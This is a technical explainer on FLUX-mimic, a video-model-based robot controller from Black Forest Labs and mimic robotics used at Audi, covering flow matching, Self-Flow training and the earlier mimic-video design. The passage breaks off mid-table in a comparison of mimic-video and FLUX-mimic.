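# FLUX-mimic: Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 video model as a robot controller, and its use at Audi

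## What was announced, and the ideas needed to follow it

FLUX-mimic is an AI model that controls robot arms and hands. It takes camera images, the robot's current position and a written instruction, and outputs the robot's next movements. Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image and video generators, developed it with mimic robotics, a Zurich company that builds robotic hands. They announced it on 23 July 2026, the same day Black Forest Labs presented FLUX 3, a model that generates images, video and sound. FLUX 3 is the core of FLUX-mimic.

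Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic* describes a division of labour based on what each side already made. Black Forest Labs supplied the backbone, a large pretrained network whose internal calculations the rest of the system uses, and its experience of training one model on several kinds of data. Mimic supplied the robots and their hands, recordings of robots at work, the smaller network that converts the backbone's calculations into movements, and the software that runs the system fast enough for a factory. The carmaker Audi supplied factory tasks, chiefly ones with flexible parts. Such work has stayed manual at Audi because its cars come in so many variants that re-engineering a conventional robot cell for each one costs too much.

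Christoph Schneider of the Audi Production Lab said in the announcement that Audi "has been testing and deploying FLUX-mimic". Stephan-Daniel Gravert, a co-founder of mimic, was more tentative. He said in mimic's press release that the company wants "to prove" that the model can meet Audi's demands on real production lines (reported in Robotics 24/7, *mimic robotics introduces FLUX-mimic, bringing frontier Video-Action Models to Audi factory floor*, 2026).

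Black Forest Labs also concluded from the project that "content creation and physical AI are two applications of the same foundation." Physical AI is the industry's term for AI that acts through machines. The reasoning is that a network must learn about contact, weight, and cause and effect to generate convincing video, because mistakes in any of these look wrong on screen. By this reasoning, a network that has learned them already has much of the knowledge needed to control a robot.

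This report examines how a network that learned to predict video can control a robot, what the robots do at Audi, and whether one model serves both video production and factory work or two specialised models are derived from the same original. The fullest technical source on the first of these is *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (Chisari, Charalambous and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by mimic and the carmaker BMW. Its measurements come from a dedicated test cell with uniform lighting, not from Audi.

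### The two companies

mimic grew out of Robert Katzschmann's Soft Robotics Lab at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university. Elvis Nava, Stefan Weirich, Gravert and Benedek Forrai worked there before they founded the company in 2024, according to Tech.eu's *mimic raises $2.5M to challenge US robotics dominance with AI-driven humanoid hands* (2024). They chose to build a hand and mount it on industrial arms that anyone can buy, since most factory jobs happen in one place and need no legs. Nava, Montesinos and colleagues (2025), in *mimic-one*, describe a version of that hand with 20 joints and 16 independent directions of movement. Tendons drive the fingers, soft silicone covers the contact surfaces, and two wide-angle cameras sit at the wrist. The human shape has a practical purpose: a person's finger movements carry over to the robot more directly, which makes it easier to steer. In November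 2025 mimic robotics (2025) reported a staff of 25 and total funding of just over $20 million.

Black Forest Labs is much larger and worked on image generation before robotics. Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and their co-founders started it in Freiburg in 2024. *From The Forest to The Stratosphere*, a profile by Germany's trade agency GTAI, traces the group back to Heidelberg University and LMU Munich, where several of them developed latent diffusion, the technique behind the open image generator Stable Diffusion. The company launched with FLUX.1, a family of models that generate images from text, and named video as its next step (Black Forest Labs, 2024). FLUX.2, which generates and edits images, followed in late November 2025, as Sifted reported. By then investors valued the company at $3.25 billion. FLUX 3 is the first FLUX model to learn from images, video and audio together, and it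 can produce up to 20 seconds of video with sound in one pass, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026).

### Timeline

- December 2025: Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025), in *mimic-video*, introduced the term "video-action model" and built one on Cosmos-Predict2, an open video model. Most of the team worked at mimic.
- February 2026: The first reports of mimic robots at Audi appeared. RoboHorizon's *Audi Deploys AI-Powered Robotic Hands on Its Production Line* (2026) described a two-armed machine that installs sealing strips. This was five months before the launch of FLUX-mimic, so these reports are evidence of the partnership and say little about the later model.
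- March 2026: Black Forest Labs published Self-Flow, the training method that it later scaled up for FLUX 3.
- 23 July 2026: Black Forest Labs presented FLUX 3, and the two companies announced FLUX-mimic.
- 22 September 2026: Black Forest Labs released a robot model of its own with downloadable weights, which Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes as a 7-billion-parameter derivative of FLUX 3.
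- 11 November 2026: mimic and BMW posted their paper on FLUX-mimic. They revised it on 17 November, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can video footage teach factory robots new tricks faster?* (2026).

### Policies and demonstrations

A conventional industrial robot repeats a path that an engineer programmed. This works well when every part arrives in the same place and keeps its shape, but badly for a rubber seal that lies differently in its box each time.

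The alternative is to let the robot choose its movements from what its sensors register at each moment. Roboticists call the rule that makes this choice a policy. Pai and colleagues write it as π(A | o, l), where o stands for the observations (recent camera images and the robot's own joint positions), l for an instruction in ordinary language, and A for a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. Given the observations and the instruction, the policy assigns probabilities to possible chunks and generates one for the robot to carry out. In modern systems, the policy is a neural network. Predicting a whole chunk at once gives smoother motion than predicting one instant at a time, and small errors build up less.

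Programmers train the network on demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through the task. In the mimic-one system, the operator wears motion-capture gloves or an Apple Vision Pro headset, and software translates the operator's hand pose into joint angles for the robot hand. The computer stores the camera images, the joint positions and the operator's commands. During training, the network receives the stored images and positions and predicts the commands. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to bring its predictions closer to the operator's commands. Nava and colleagues describe the trained network as "a drop-in replacement for the teleoperator".

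Engineers call this imitation learning, and it works reliably only in situations that resemble the recordings. If the robot grips a part slightly askew, it may end up in a position that no operator demonstrated. The mimic-one team therefore randomised the starting positions, put irrelevant objects on the table in about half of the recordings and changed the table, background or lighting roughly every hundred recordings. The operators labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and another person then removed shaky grasps and ambiguous endings. After training a first policy and noting how it failed, the team put the robot in those failed states and recorded operators recovering from them. For one precise task, pushing a battery into a slot, the team gathered 1,192 successful recordings, but the policy completed only 37.5% of its test attempts.

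All of this takes skilled people's time and ties up equipment. MoveTheNeedle.news points out in its account of the BMW work that the robot, parts and fixtures must be in one place for every recording. Chisari and colleagues call the collection of task-specific data "the dominant cost of deploying learned policies in the factory today". The main advantage mimic advertises for FLUX-mimic is that it needs fewer demonstrations, which would change which jobs are worth automating. According to mimic's press release, a task can require as little as 30 minutes of robot data, depending on difficulty, compared with 30 hours or more for earlier methods. That comparison is hard to interpret without knowing how often the robot succeeds after each amount of training.

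### Two kinds of pretraining

A robot policy can learn from fewer demonstrations if it starts from a network already trained on data that is easier to get. Until recently, the usual starting point was a model trained on images and text from the internet. A policy built this way is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Well-known examples are RT-2, OpenVLA and π0.5. The last is a 2025 model from the American company Physical Intelligence and is the main comparison in the BMW paper.

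A VLA's backbone has learned to connect words with pictures. If the VLA is told to pick a black foam cover out of a purple bin, it will probably locate both, even if no demonstration included that bin. But a captioned photograph of a foam cover does not show how the foam bends when two fingers pinch it, or what happens when it catches on the edge of a slot. Pai and colleagues argue that a VLA has to learn these dynamics almost entirely from robot demonstrations, the scarcest data available.

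A video-action model, or VAM, starts from a backbone that has learned to predict video. To continue a clip of hands pressing a plug into a socket, the network must predict how the hands and the plug will move. Ordinary footage of people at work is therefore useful for training, even though it contains no motor commands. The robot demonstrations then only have to teach the link between a predicted change in the scene and the commands that would produce it on a particular robot.

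A smaller network attached to the backbone, called the action decoder (or "action expert" in the BMW paper), learns this link. It reads the backbone's features, which are numbers computed in the intermediate layers that encode information about the scene, so it does not need a finished video. It combines these features with the robot's joint positions to produce an action chunk. Engineers can train the decoder alone and leave the backbone's weights unchanged (a "frozen" backbone), or they can train both.

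The two families do differ, but mimic's account simplifies the difference. π0.5 was also trained on demonstrations from many different robots, so its knowledge of motion does not depend on still images or on one buyer's recordings. FLUX-mimic still needs action data from the robot it will control. The case for video also assumes that the features that help a network generate a plausible future are the ones a robot needs. Only experiments can test this assumption, which could be wrong because a video can look right even when the plug it shows is two millimetres from its socket.

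The terms "world action model" (WAM) and "video-action model" (VAM) overlap, so the choice between them does not indicate a technical difference. Black Forest Labs calls FLUX 3 Action a WAM, a label for policies that predict future video and actions together. FLUX-mimic is called a VAM, but in the BMW paper it is also trained to predict both together. Chisari and colleagues list DreamZero as a VAM, although its own paper is titled *World action models are zero-shot policies*.

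### Flow matching

FLUX-mimic has two parts, a backbone that predicts video and a decoder that predicts actions. Both are trained with flow matching, which teaches a network to turn random noise, step by step, into something that resembles the training data. FLUX.1 already used flow matching for still images.

A single number is enough to show how it works. Suppose that an operator moved a robot's finger by 0.8 on some scale. This is the clean value. The computer draws a random number, say −0.4, as the noise value. It also picks a mixing level t between 0 and 1, where 0 means entirely clean and 1 means entirely noise, and blends the two:

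mixture = (1 − t) × clean value + t × noise value

With t = 0.25, the mixture of the clean value (0.8) and the noise value (−0.4) is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. The direction from clean to noise is the noise value minus the clean value, or −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. The network receives the mixture (0.5), the level (0.25) and any context, such as the camera images, and must predict the direction (−1.2). If it predicts −1.0, its error is 0.2, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the square of that error. Training repeats this with other recordings, random numbers and mixing levels, many millions of times for a large model.

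To generate a new value, the computer uses the trained network to follow the path in reverse. In the example, it gets from 0.5 back to the clean end by subtracting 0.25 × (−1.2), which gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, the value the operator used. In actual use, the clean value is unknown. The computer starts with pure noise at t = 1, runs the network to get a direction, moves a little way against it, and repeats from the new position until t reaches 0. Each pass through the network is a denoising step.

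Several steps are needed because the network is never given the clean value and can only predict an average. Suppose half the operators steered left around an obstacle (−1) and half steered right (+1). Pure noise carries no information about which side to take, so the network's best prediction points towards the average, 0. A single large step would therefore steer the robot into the obstacle. With small steps, a starting value slightly to the right of centre makes the right-hand route a little more likely, so the next prediction shifts that way and the value ends near +1. A different random start ends near −1. Robot researchers adopted flow matching and the closely related diffusion methods in large part because these methods can settle on one of several valid movements without blending them.

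In FLUX-mimic, a long list of numbers replaces the single number. The clean value is an entire action chunk from a demonstration for the decoder, and a compressed encoding of several video frames for the backbone. The two parts also do different amounts of denoising when the robot is working. In the version in the BMW paper, the backbone makes one denoising step on the video, far too few for a finished picture, and passes the resulting features to the decoder, which fully denoises the action chunk.

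## Training the video model

Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 on images, sound and tens of millions of hours of general video, plus hundreds of thousands of hours of video of people and robots handling objects. Chisari and colleagues give a smaller total of "millions of hours", which includes the handling footage. By both accounts, most of the material has nothing to do with robots. The handling footage, which includes mimic's own industrial recordings, shows the close work with hands and grippers that a factory robot has to do.

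Video prediction took over 95% of the computation, and much of that is due to the volume of video data. A separate compression network, called an autoencoder, first converts each small block of a clip into a token, which is a short list of numbers. The large network then processes the sequence of tokens rather than the pixels themselves. In *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis*, Chefer, Esser and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders that turn a block of 16 × 16 pixels over four frames into one token, and a second of sound into 25 tokens. At those rates, a second of 720p video at 24 frames per second takes 21,600 tokens, and its soundtrack adds about 0.1%. Black Forest Labs puts sound's share of a 720p clip at under 0.5%.

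Black Forest Labs expects robot actions to behave like sound when added to a video model. Both take few numbers to describe and depend closely on what the camera shows, so a network that has already learned video should be able to add either one with little extra training. The comparison is reasonable for the amount of computation needed but weaker for data. Cameras usually record sound along with the picture, so paired video and sound are plentiful, whereas motor commands exist only where somebody logged them on a robot.

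### Why good video is not enough

For a robot's action decoder to work well, the backbone must predict correctly what will happen, and its features must hold that prediction in a form that a small network can easily read. For example, a backbone may predict perfectly that a plug will tilt as it enters a socket, but spread the plug's angle in a complicated way over thousands of numbers. The decoder then has to use the few robot demonstrations to learn how to reconstruct the angle.

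Flow matching on its own trains the first property more than the second. Ordinary flow matching adds the same amount of noise to every token of a clip, so the network can often clean up a token using only its immediate neighbours, without representing what the scene contains. Chefer and colleagues argue that training this way does little to make the network form features that describe objects and their relations.

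Researchers had mostly pursued the two properties separately, with some building generators and others building encoders. An encoder is a network that turns an image into features useful for recognising things but cannot generate anything. A popular way to combine the two properties was to use a finished encoder to help train a generator. In REPA, a 2024 technique, the generator is also trained to make its intermediate features resemble those of the encoder, usually DINOv2 from Meta. Even an encoder with 86 million parameters improves a much larger generator considerably.

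Borrowing an existing encoder has drawbacks for a model like FLUX 3. When Chefer and colleagues replaced the small DINOv2 encoder with larger, more capable ones from the same family, the generated images got worse, and the most capable encoder produced the worst images. An encoder trained on still images also learns nothing about sound and little about motion, so a model that learns images, video and audio would need several encoders, each emphasizing different features.

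### Self-Flow, step by step

Self-Flow does without the external encoder. The network learns to predict its own features, as they would be if it had received a cleaner copy of the input. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The computer takes a training example and draws two noise levels, t and s, at random from the same distribution.
2. It draws a random mask over the tokens. Tokens inside the mask get level s and the others get level t. The mask covers about 25% of the tokens for images, 50% for sound and 10% for video.
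3. The network in training, called the student, receives this mixed input, together with the noise level of each token.
4. A second copy of the network, called the teacher, receives the same tokens with the same random noise, but with every token at the lower of the two levels.
5. The student predicts the flow direction for each token, as in ordinary flow matching. From its own features about 30% of the way through its layers, it also predicts the teacher's features about 70% of the way through.

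The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher isn't trained separately. After each step, the teacher's new weights are 99.99% its old weights and 0.01% the student's, which amounts to averaging over roughly the last 10,000 steps. The target therefore changes slowly and improves as the student improves.

Chisari and colleagues summarise the training objective as

L_pretrain = L_video + λ_rep · L_rep

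L_video is the flow matching error, the squared difference between the predicted and true directions. L_rep is the negative cosine similarity between the student's predicted features and the teacher's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so with the minus sign, a better match lowers the total. The weight λ_rep sets how much the feature task counts relative to the generation task. Chefer and colleagues, who write it as γ, used 0.8 in all their experiments.

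As an example, suppose a clip of a hand pushing a plug into a socket gives four tokens, each a single number. The computer draws t = 0.25 and s = 0.75, and the mask selects only token 3, which covers the spot where the plug meets the socket.

| Token | Clean value | Noise value | Student's noise level | Student's input | Teacher's input | Direction to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.2 |
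| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.2 |

Both inputs come from the flow-matching mixing formula. For token 3, the student receives 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.40, which is mostly noise. The teacher receives 0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.00, which is much closer to the clean value of −0.2.

Suppose the student predicts the directions −1.1, 0.5, 0.4 and −1.2. Its errors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0, and the average of their squares, L_video, is 0.045. Suppose also that the teacher's features for token 3 are (0.6, 0.8) and the student predicts (1, 0), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the similarities for tokens 1, 2 and 4 are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the average over all four is 0.8 and L_rep is −0.8. With a weight of 0.8 on L_rep, the total loss is 0.045 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = −0.595. A perfect feature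 match on token 3 would lower the total to −0.675.

The student can improve most on token 3, whose own input contains very little information about the plug. The useful evidence is in the other three tokens, which show the hand and the socket fairly clearly. The student has to relate these parts of the scene to one another to predict what the teacher computed for the point of contact. A real video sequence in the experiments had about 3,000 tokens of 48 numbers each, so there were far more relations to learn.

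The method uses only two noise levels because generation starts from noise that is equally strong everywhere. Chefer and colleagues also tried replacing some tokens with pure noise and giving every token its own random level. Both made the generated images much worse, which the team attributes to the network rarely being trained on evenly noisy inputs. With two levels drawn from the usual distribution, each individual token is exposed to the same range of noise as in ordinary training. The mixed noise slightly improved images even without the feature task.

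The team also removed parts of the method one at a time in a model that generates images from the ImageNet categories. Dropping the feature task raised the generation error by over 4 points, and dropping the mask while keeping the feature task raised it by over 1 point. Limiting the difference between the two noise levels to 0.2 raised the error almost as much as having no mask, so the gain depends on the student and the teacher receiving substantially different inputs. The method requires an additional pass through the teacher at every training step, but generation takes no more compute than before because it uses a single network.

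### Results for images, video and sound

Chefer and colleagues trained models of about 625 million parameters, one for each medium and training method. The image models trained on 20 million captioned images, the video models on 6 million captioned clips and the sound models on about a million ten-second music recordings. The team scored the models by Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of features that a recognition network extracts from real and generated samples. A lower score means the generated samples are statistically closer to real ones.

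| Training method | Images | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow matching | 4.08 | 50.95 | 148.87 |
| With the DINOv2 encoder | 3.92 | 49.59 | – |
| With an encoder chosen for the medium | 3.97 (SigLIP 2) | 51.52 (Depth Anything 3), 53.55 (V-JEPA 2) | 148.88 (MERT) |
| SRA, without an external encoder | 3.70 | 49.75 | 147.22 |
| Self-Flow | 3.61 | 47.81 | 145.65 |

Compared with plain flow matching, Self-Flow reduced the error by 11.5% for images, 6.2% for video and 2.2% for sound. The video result is the most relevant to robots. Using V-JEPA 2 or Depth Anything 3 as an encoder gave worse results than using none, although V-JEPA 2's handling of motion and Depth Anything 3's handling of distances should have made them the best suited to video.

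SRA, an earlier method, also takes its feature targets from the generator itself, so it is a stricter comparison than plain flow matching. It achieved about four fifths of Self-Flow's improvement on images, but less than two fifths on video. The sound result deserves some caution because the gain is small and the team tried four mask sizes for Self-Flow in addition to the noise settings it tried for every method. The team reports that Self-Flow also compared well across the other settings.

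FLUX 3 handles images, video and sound in a single model, so the team also trained 625-million-parameter models on all three together. Each medium had its own input and output layers but shared all the other weights. The team repeated the training with five weightings of the three media. Self-Flow beat plain flow matching on every measure under every weighting, by 3 to 9% for images and 4 to 9% on the main video measure, with smaller gains for sound.

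The media competed for the network's capacity, however. Moving the emphasis from video to sound raised the plain model's video error from 62.7 to 116, and Self-Flow reduced this increase only slightly. This fits poorly with the simplest version of Black Forest Labs' argument, in which images, video and sound are views of one reality and learning each helps with the others. The argument gets more support from another experiment, in which the team further trained models to generate video and sound together. Models that had started with all three media produced better video than those that had started with video alone. But they also already had trained sound layers, which the others had to learn from scratch, so shared knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

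These measurements all assess the model's output, but a robot controller uses its features. The most direct test of the features was a linear probe on the ImageNet models. The team froze each network and trained a simple classifier, a weighted sum, to name the object in an image from the features of one layer. Such a classifier can use only information that is easy to read from the features. After 2 million training steps, the early and middle layers of the Self-Flow network gave clearly better results than those of the plain one. However, the probe tested for object categories, not the positions, angles and motion that a decoder needs to push a plug into a socket.

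### Simulated robot tasks

Chefer and colleagues then tested whether the better features help with robot control. They took two of the models trained on all three media, one with Self-Flow and one with plain flow matching, and trained both further on 73,500 recordings from RT-1, a Google dataset of a one-armed robot with a gripper. Given one camera image and a written instruction, each model predicted 49 frames of video and six actions. Each action was seven numbers, six for the arm's movement and one for the gripper.

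The test used SIMPLER, a simulator built for policies of this kind. After the simulated robot carried out all six actions, the simulator rendered a new image and the model predicted again. The tasks fell into four groups: picking up a Coke can (15 trials), opening or closing a drawer (18), moving one object near another (10), and opening a drawer and putting an object inside (7). The team tested each model after every 10,000 training steps, up to 100,000, and ran the full set of trials twice each time.

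The Self-Flow model had the higher average success rate throughout. After 30,000 steps it was ahead in all four groups, and the plain model had never completed the open-and-place task. By 100,000 steps the two were about equal on the can and the drawer, but the Self-Flow model was still clearly ahead on the tasks with two objects or two stages. One would expect this pattern if Self-Flow mainly improves how a network represents relations between objects.

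The tests had few trials. The open-and-place task had 14 per test, so one more success raised its rate by 7 percentage points. It counted for a quarter of the average, the same as the drawer task, which had 36 trials. The consistent lead across ten tests makes luck a less likely explanation, but all ten come from the same two training runs, and another pair of runs could give a larger or smaller gap.

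Black Forest Labs reports that Self-Flow reached a given success rate in half the training steps, which saves computing time. The company concludes from this that "less data is needed to reach the same capability." That doesn't follow, because a training step is one adjustment of the weights, and both models trained on the same 73,500 recordings. To find out whether Self-Flow needs fewer demonstrations, the team would have had to train both models on progressively smaller sets of recordings and compare them.

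The simulation also differed from FLUX-mimic in using one network, with some added input and output layers, to predict video and actions together. FLUX-mimic has a separate action decoder, which depends even more on features that are easy to read. The simulation results are encouraging for that design but don't test it directly.

### From small models to FLUX 3

The best evidence that Self-Flow keeps working in larger models comes from image generation. Chefer and colleagues trained image models of four sizes, from 290 million to 1 billion parameters, with each of two methods, Self-Flow and REPA. Self-Flow's lead grew with each increase in size, and its 625-million-parameter model beat the 1-billion-parameter REPA model. In a separate comparison, REPA needed about 2.8 times as much training as Self-Flow to reach the same quality.

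A network with a quarter fewer layers takes less time per pass, which matters for a robot that has to react quickly. Black Forest Labs makes this argument for FLUX-mimic and illustrates it with a chart of CLIP scores, which rate how well a generated image matches its caption. Neither the chart nor the scaling experiment includes a robot, so they don't show whether a shallower Self-Flow backbone controls one as well as a deeper conventional backbone.

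The largest model in the Self-Flow paper had 4 billion parameters, but the team used it only to show sample images and videos. Hugging Face's *FLUX 3 Model Overview* does not give the parameter count of FLUX 3, but figures are available for two smaller models in the family. FLUX 3 Action has 7 billion parameters, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) gives 5.6 billion for an image model, not counting the part that processes the text prompt. Even these are several times larger than any model Chefer and colleagues used to measure the benefit of Self-Flow.

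The difference in data is much greater. The small video models trained on clips of 45 frames, about two seconds, at a height of 192 pixels. One pass through the 6 million clips covered around 3,200 hours of footage, compared with tens of millions of hours for FLUX 3. Video also made up only about 30% of the training steps for the small models later used in the robot tests, and a similar share of their training time, since the team had set up steps to take roughly the same time for each medium. For FLUX 3, video accounted for over 95% of the training compute.

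The benefit of Self-Flow could grow or shrink with scale. Its growing lead over REPA suggests that larger networks make better use of it. But in the simulator, the plain model caught up on the simpler tasks after longer training, and a network trained on thousands of times more video might form good features without Self-Flow. The Black Forest Labs announcement of FLUX 3 includes a chart comparing Self-Flow with plain flow matching, but the robot half of the chart uses the same measure as the small experiments, an average over four groups of tasks.

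Isolating the effect of Self-Flow would require training a second FLUX 3 on the same footage with plain flow matching and connecting it to the same action decoder. That would roughly double an already very large training cost. In their robot tests, Chisari and colleagues compare FLUX-mimic with policies that have different backbones and training data, so any advantage they find could come from Self-Flow, the amount of video or the footage of industrial work.

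## Getting robot actions out of a video model

A video model predicts what a camera will show next, but a robot needs numbers for its joints. FLUX-mimic produces those numbers with a method that Pai and colleagues developed for its predecessor, mimic-video. The video model starts to predict how the scene will change but stops part-way, and a decoder turns the features computed so far into movements.

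### From a change in the scene to a movement

If an object drifts right in the video from a robot's wrist camera, the hand is probably moving left. *Giving Robots a Hand* (2023) uses this example to explain inverse dynamics, or working out an action from the change it causes. A network trained to do this is called an inverse dynamics model.

Inverse dynamics is easier to learn than imitation. A policy that receives only the present image has to work out what should happen next, whereas an inverse dynamics model also receives the outcome and only has to find the movement that led to it. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) applied this to the game Minecraft by training an inverse dynamics model on a small set of recordings with logged actions, then using it to label a far larger collection of internet videos. A policy then learned to play by imitating the labeled videos. The survey *Agentic World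 Modeling* (2026) warns that errors in such labels accumulate in unusual situations, where a policy most needs reliable data.

A working robot has no recording of its own future, so a video model has to supply one. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write the combination as

p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) · p(a | o, l, v) dv

where v is the future video, a is the action chunk, and o and l stand for the observation and the instruction as before. The first factor inside the integral is the video model, which gives the probability of each possible future. The second is the inverse dynamics model, which gives the probability of each action chunk if that future is to happen. The integral adds up the results over all possible futures.

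Earlier systems such as UniPi generated the future frames in full and passed them to a separate inverse dynamics model to infer the actions. *TAPESTRY* (Collins, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors in the video carry over into the actions, and that generating the frames takes too long for a robot that has to react. mimic-video also uses a separate model for the actions, but it doesn't finish generating the video.

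### How mimic-video works

The backbone of mimic-video, Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2, has 2 billion parameters. It is a transformer, a network whose layers let each token collect information from other tokens, an operation called attention. In every layer, the video tokens first exchange information with one another and then take in information from the written instruction. To choose the robot's next movements, the system goes through four stages:

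1. The computer encodes the last five camera frames as clean tokens and fills the tokens for the next 56 frames with random noise. At five frames per second, those 56 frames cover 11.2 seconds.
2. The backbone denoises the future frames from level 1 (pure noise) down to a chosen level, τ_v. If τ_v is 1, the system skips this stage.
3. The backbone processes all the tokens once more, but only as far as layer 19. The features from that layer go to the decoder.
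4. The decoder starts with a random action chunk that covers three seconds and denoises it completely, using the video features at each step.

With τ_v = 1, the backbone's input contains only noise in place of the future video. The features it passes to the decoder are still useful because it was trained to predict the direction from the clean video to the noise, which requires an estimate of the clean video. It can base that estimate only on the five past frames and the instruction, so its intermediate features have to encode where the hands and objects are likely to go.

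The decoder has about 500 million parameters. Each of its layers attends first to the video features and then to the other actions in the chunk, which keeps the movement consistent. The decoder also receives the robot's joint positions, but the team hid these in 20% of training examples so that it would not rely on them too heavily.

Training has two stages. The team first adapts the backbone to video of the robot at work, without action data, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The team then freezes the backbone and trains the decoder from scratch on demonstrations. During this training, the decoder's features come from the real continuation of each recording, with noise added. When the robot is operating, they come from the backbone's prediction, which may be wrong.

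Pai and colleagues measured how much this difference matters by giving the decoder features from video of what an expert actually did next. The robot then succeeded almost every time, even when the backbone had never been adapted to robot footage. With predicted video it succeeded less often, although adapting the backbone helped. The team concludes that control "effectively reduces to visual prediction". The experiment shows that the decoder can translate a correct future into movements. But the expert video also contained the solution to the task, including where to grip and which way to turn, so it is less clear how much a modest improvement in video prediction would help.

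### What the experiments found

The main comparison was with a VLA that Pai and colleagues built by putting the same kind of decoder on PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model pretrained on images and text. They call it "π0.5-style" because it follows the design of π0.5 but lacks that model's pretraining on many robots. Leaving out that pretraining makes the comparison a fairer test of video against image-text pretraining, but it also makes the baseline weaker than the π0.5 that companies can download.

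| Test | π0.5-style VLA | mimic-video |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, four tasks | 35.4% | 46.9% |
| LIBERO, 30 tasks | 85.9% | 93.9% |
| Real robot: packing a measuring tape | 22.2% | 72.2% |
| Real robot: moving a package to a conveyor | 60.7% | 92.6% |

The SIMPLER tests used a simulated WidowX arm and policies trained on BridgeDataV2, a public set of recordings. The success rates are all multiples of 1/24, which implies 24 trials per task. If so, mimic-video succeeded in 45 of 96 trials and the VLA in 34. Eight of the 11 additional successes came from one task with an eggplant, and the VLA was slightly better at stacking blocks.

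LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks with 50 demonstrations each. mimic-video scored higher than the VLA in all three task groups, though OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA pretrained on other robots' data, reached 96.9%.

The real robot had two Franka arms with mimic's own hands. One task was to put a measuring tape into a box and the box onto a moving conveyor, and the other was to move a package onto the conveyor. Each policy had 54 trials per task, with the objects in different starting positions. The decoders trained on 2 hours 14 minutes of demonstrations for the tape task and 1 hour 33 minutes for the package task. These totals exclude the 200 hours of robot video used to adapt the backbone.

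mimic-video had only one fixed camera in these tests, and the robot's hands often blocked its view. A smaller policy without a video backbone succeeded in 42.6% of the tape trials and 74.1% of the package trials with extra cameras on the wrists, but only 11% and 30% without them. mimic-video beat both versions. Pai and colleagues attribute this to the backbone's ability to predict what is happening behind the hands, which is plausible, although the experiment did not isolate it from the other differences between the policies.

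The team measured the tenfold gain in sample efficiency on LIBERO by training decoders on smaller and smaller portions of the demonstrations. With 10% of them, or five per task, mimic-video matched the best result the VLA's decoder reached with any amount. With one demonstration per task, it still succeeded in 77% of trials. The gain applies only to the demonstrations with logged actions used to train the decoder, since the backbone was trained separately on LIBERO video. The VLA's backbone had already trained on actions from the same tasks, which should have favoured the VLA.

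mimic-video's decoder also needed about half as many training steps as the VLA's, which is the basis for the claim of twofold faster convergence. Each step was far more expensive, however. Pai and colleagues put the cost at 3.8 quadrillion arithmetic operations for mimic-video and 55 trillion for the VLA, a ratio of about 69. Half the steps at 69 times the cost still comes to roughly 35 times as much computation. The team argues that this is a good trade because computing power is easier to buy than skilled operators' time.

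### How far to denoise the video

Pai and colleagues tested whether a clearer prediction of the future helps the robot by varying τ_v, the noise level of the predicted video, on the SIMPLER tasks without retraining the model. They write in the text that performance was best at τ_v = 1, with no denoising at all, but in the caption to the same results they put the peak at an intermediate level. The success rates partly support both claims. Pure noise gave the best average for a single setting, 46.9%. When the team chose a level separately for each task, three of the four tasks improved and the average rose to 56.3%. That figure is probably too high, because the team picked the levels using the same trials it reported, and there were few trials per task.

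The team gives two reasons why more denoising can hurt. First, a finished prediction may contain mistakes that were absent from the decoder's training data, and leaving some noise in the video hides them. Second, the backbone's features become less informative near the end of denoising. When its input is almost clean, the network needs to change very little, so it no longer has to predict how the scene will develop. An experiment with real future video, which contains no prediction mistakes, supports the second explanation. The decoder's error was lowest at a level of about 0.4 and rose sharply as the video became fully clean.

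In *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio*, Mishra, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried many versions of a similar design with a newer Cosmos backbone and got the best results at an intermediate noise level. Near pure noise, the features of future frames had little structure and the decoder relied on the current image. When little noise remained, the policy was more likely to follow a detailed but wrong prediction. A single pass from pure noise is therefore attractive mainly for its speed, and may be somewhat less accurate.

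They also found that the decoder sometimes repeated a movement from the demonstrations even when the backbone had predicted the right outcome. This happened in a test of new combinations of familiar steps. For example, a robot that had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and a bowl on a cabinet had to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Three published policies with video backbones succeeded in over 97% of trials on familiar tasks but only 6 to 11% on new combinations. On the new combinations, π0.5 succeeded in 26.8% of trials and the team's own best design in 55.7%. The test did not include mimic-video, but its results suggest that a video backbone does not automatically make a robot adaptable.

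To find out when a decoder uses the prediction, Mishra and colleagues divided the decoder's attention to future frames by its attention to the current one. This ratio was higher in successful trials. It rose while the robot was choosing an object or a destination and fell while the robot was gripping or placing something, when the exact present position matters more.

### What FLUX-mimic changes

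FLUX-mimic follows the same plan with a different backbone and a differently connected decoder. The version that Chisari and colleagues describe compares with mimic-video on the two-handed robot as follows:

| | mimic-video | FLUX-mimic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for the backbone | Cosmos-Predict2 | FLUX 3 |
| Cameras | One fixed | One fixed and one on each wrist |
| Past video | 5 frames at 5 per second | 5 frames at 5 per second |
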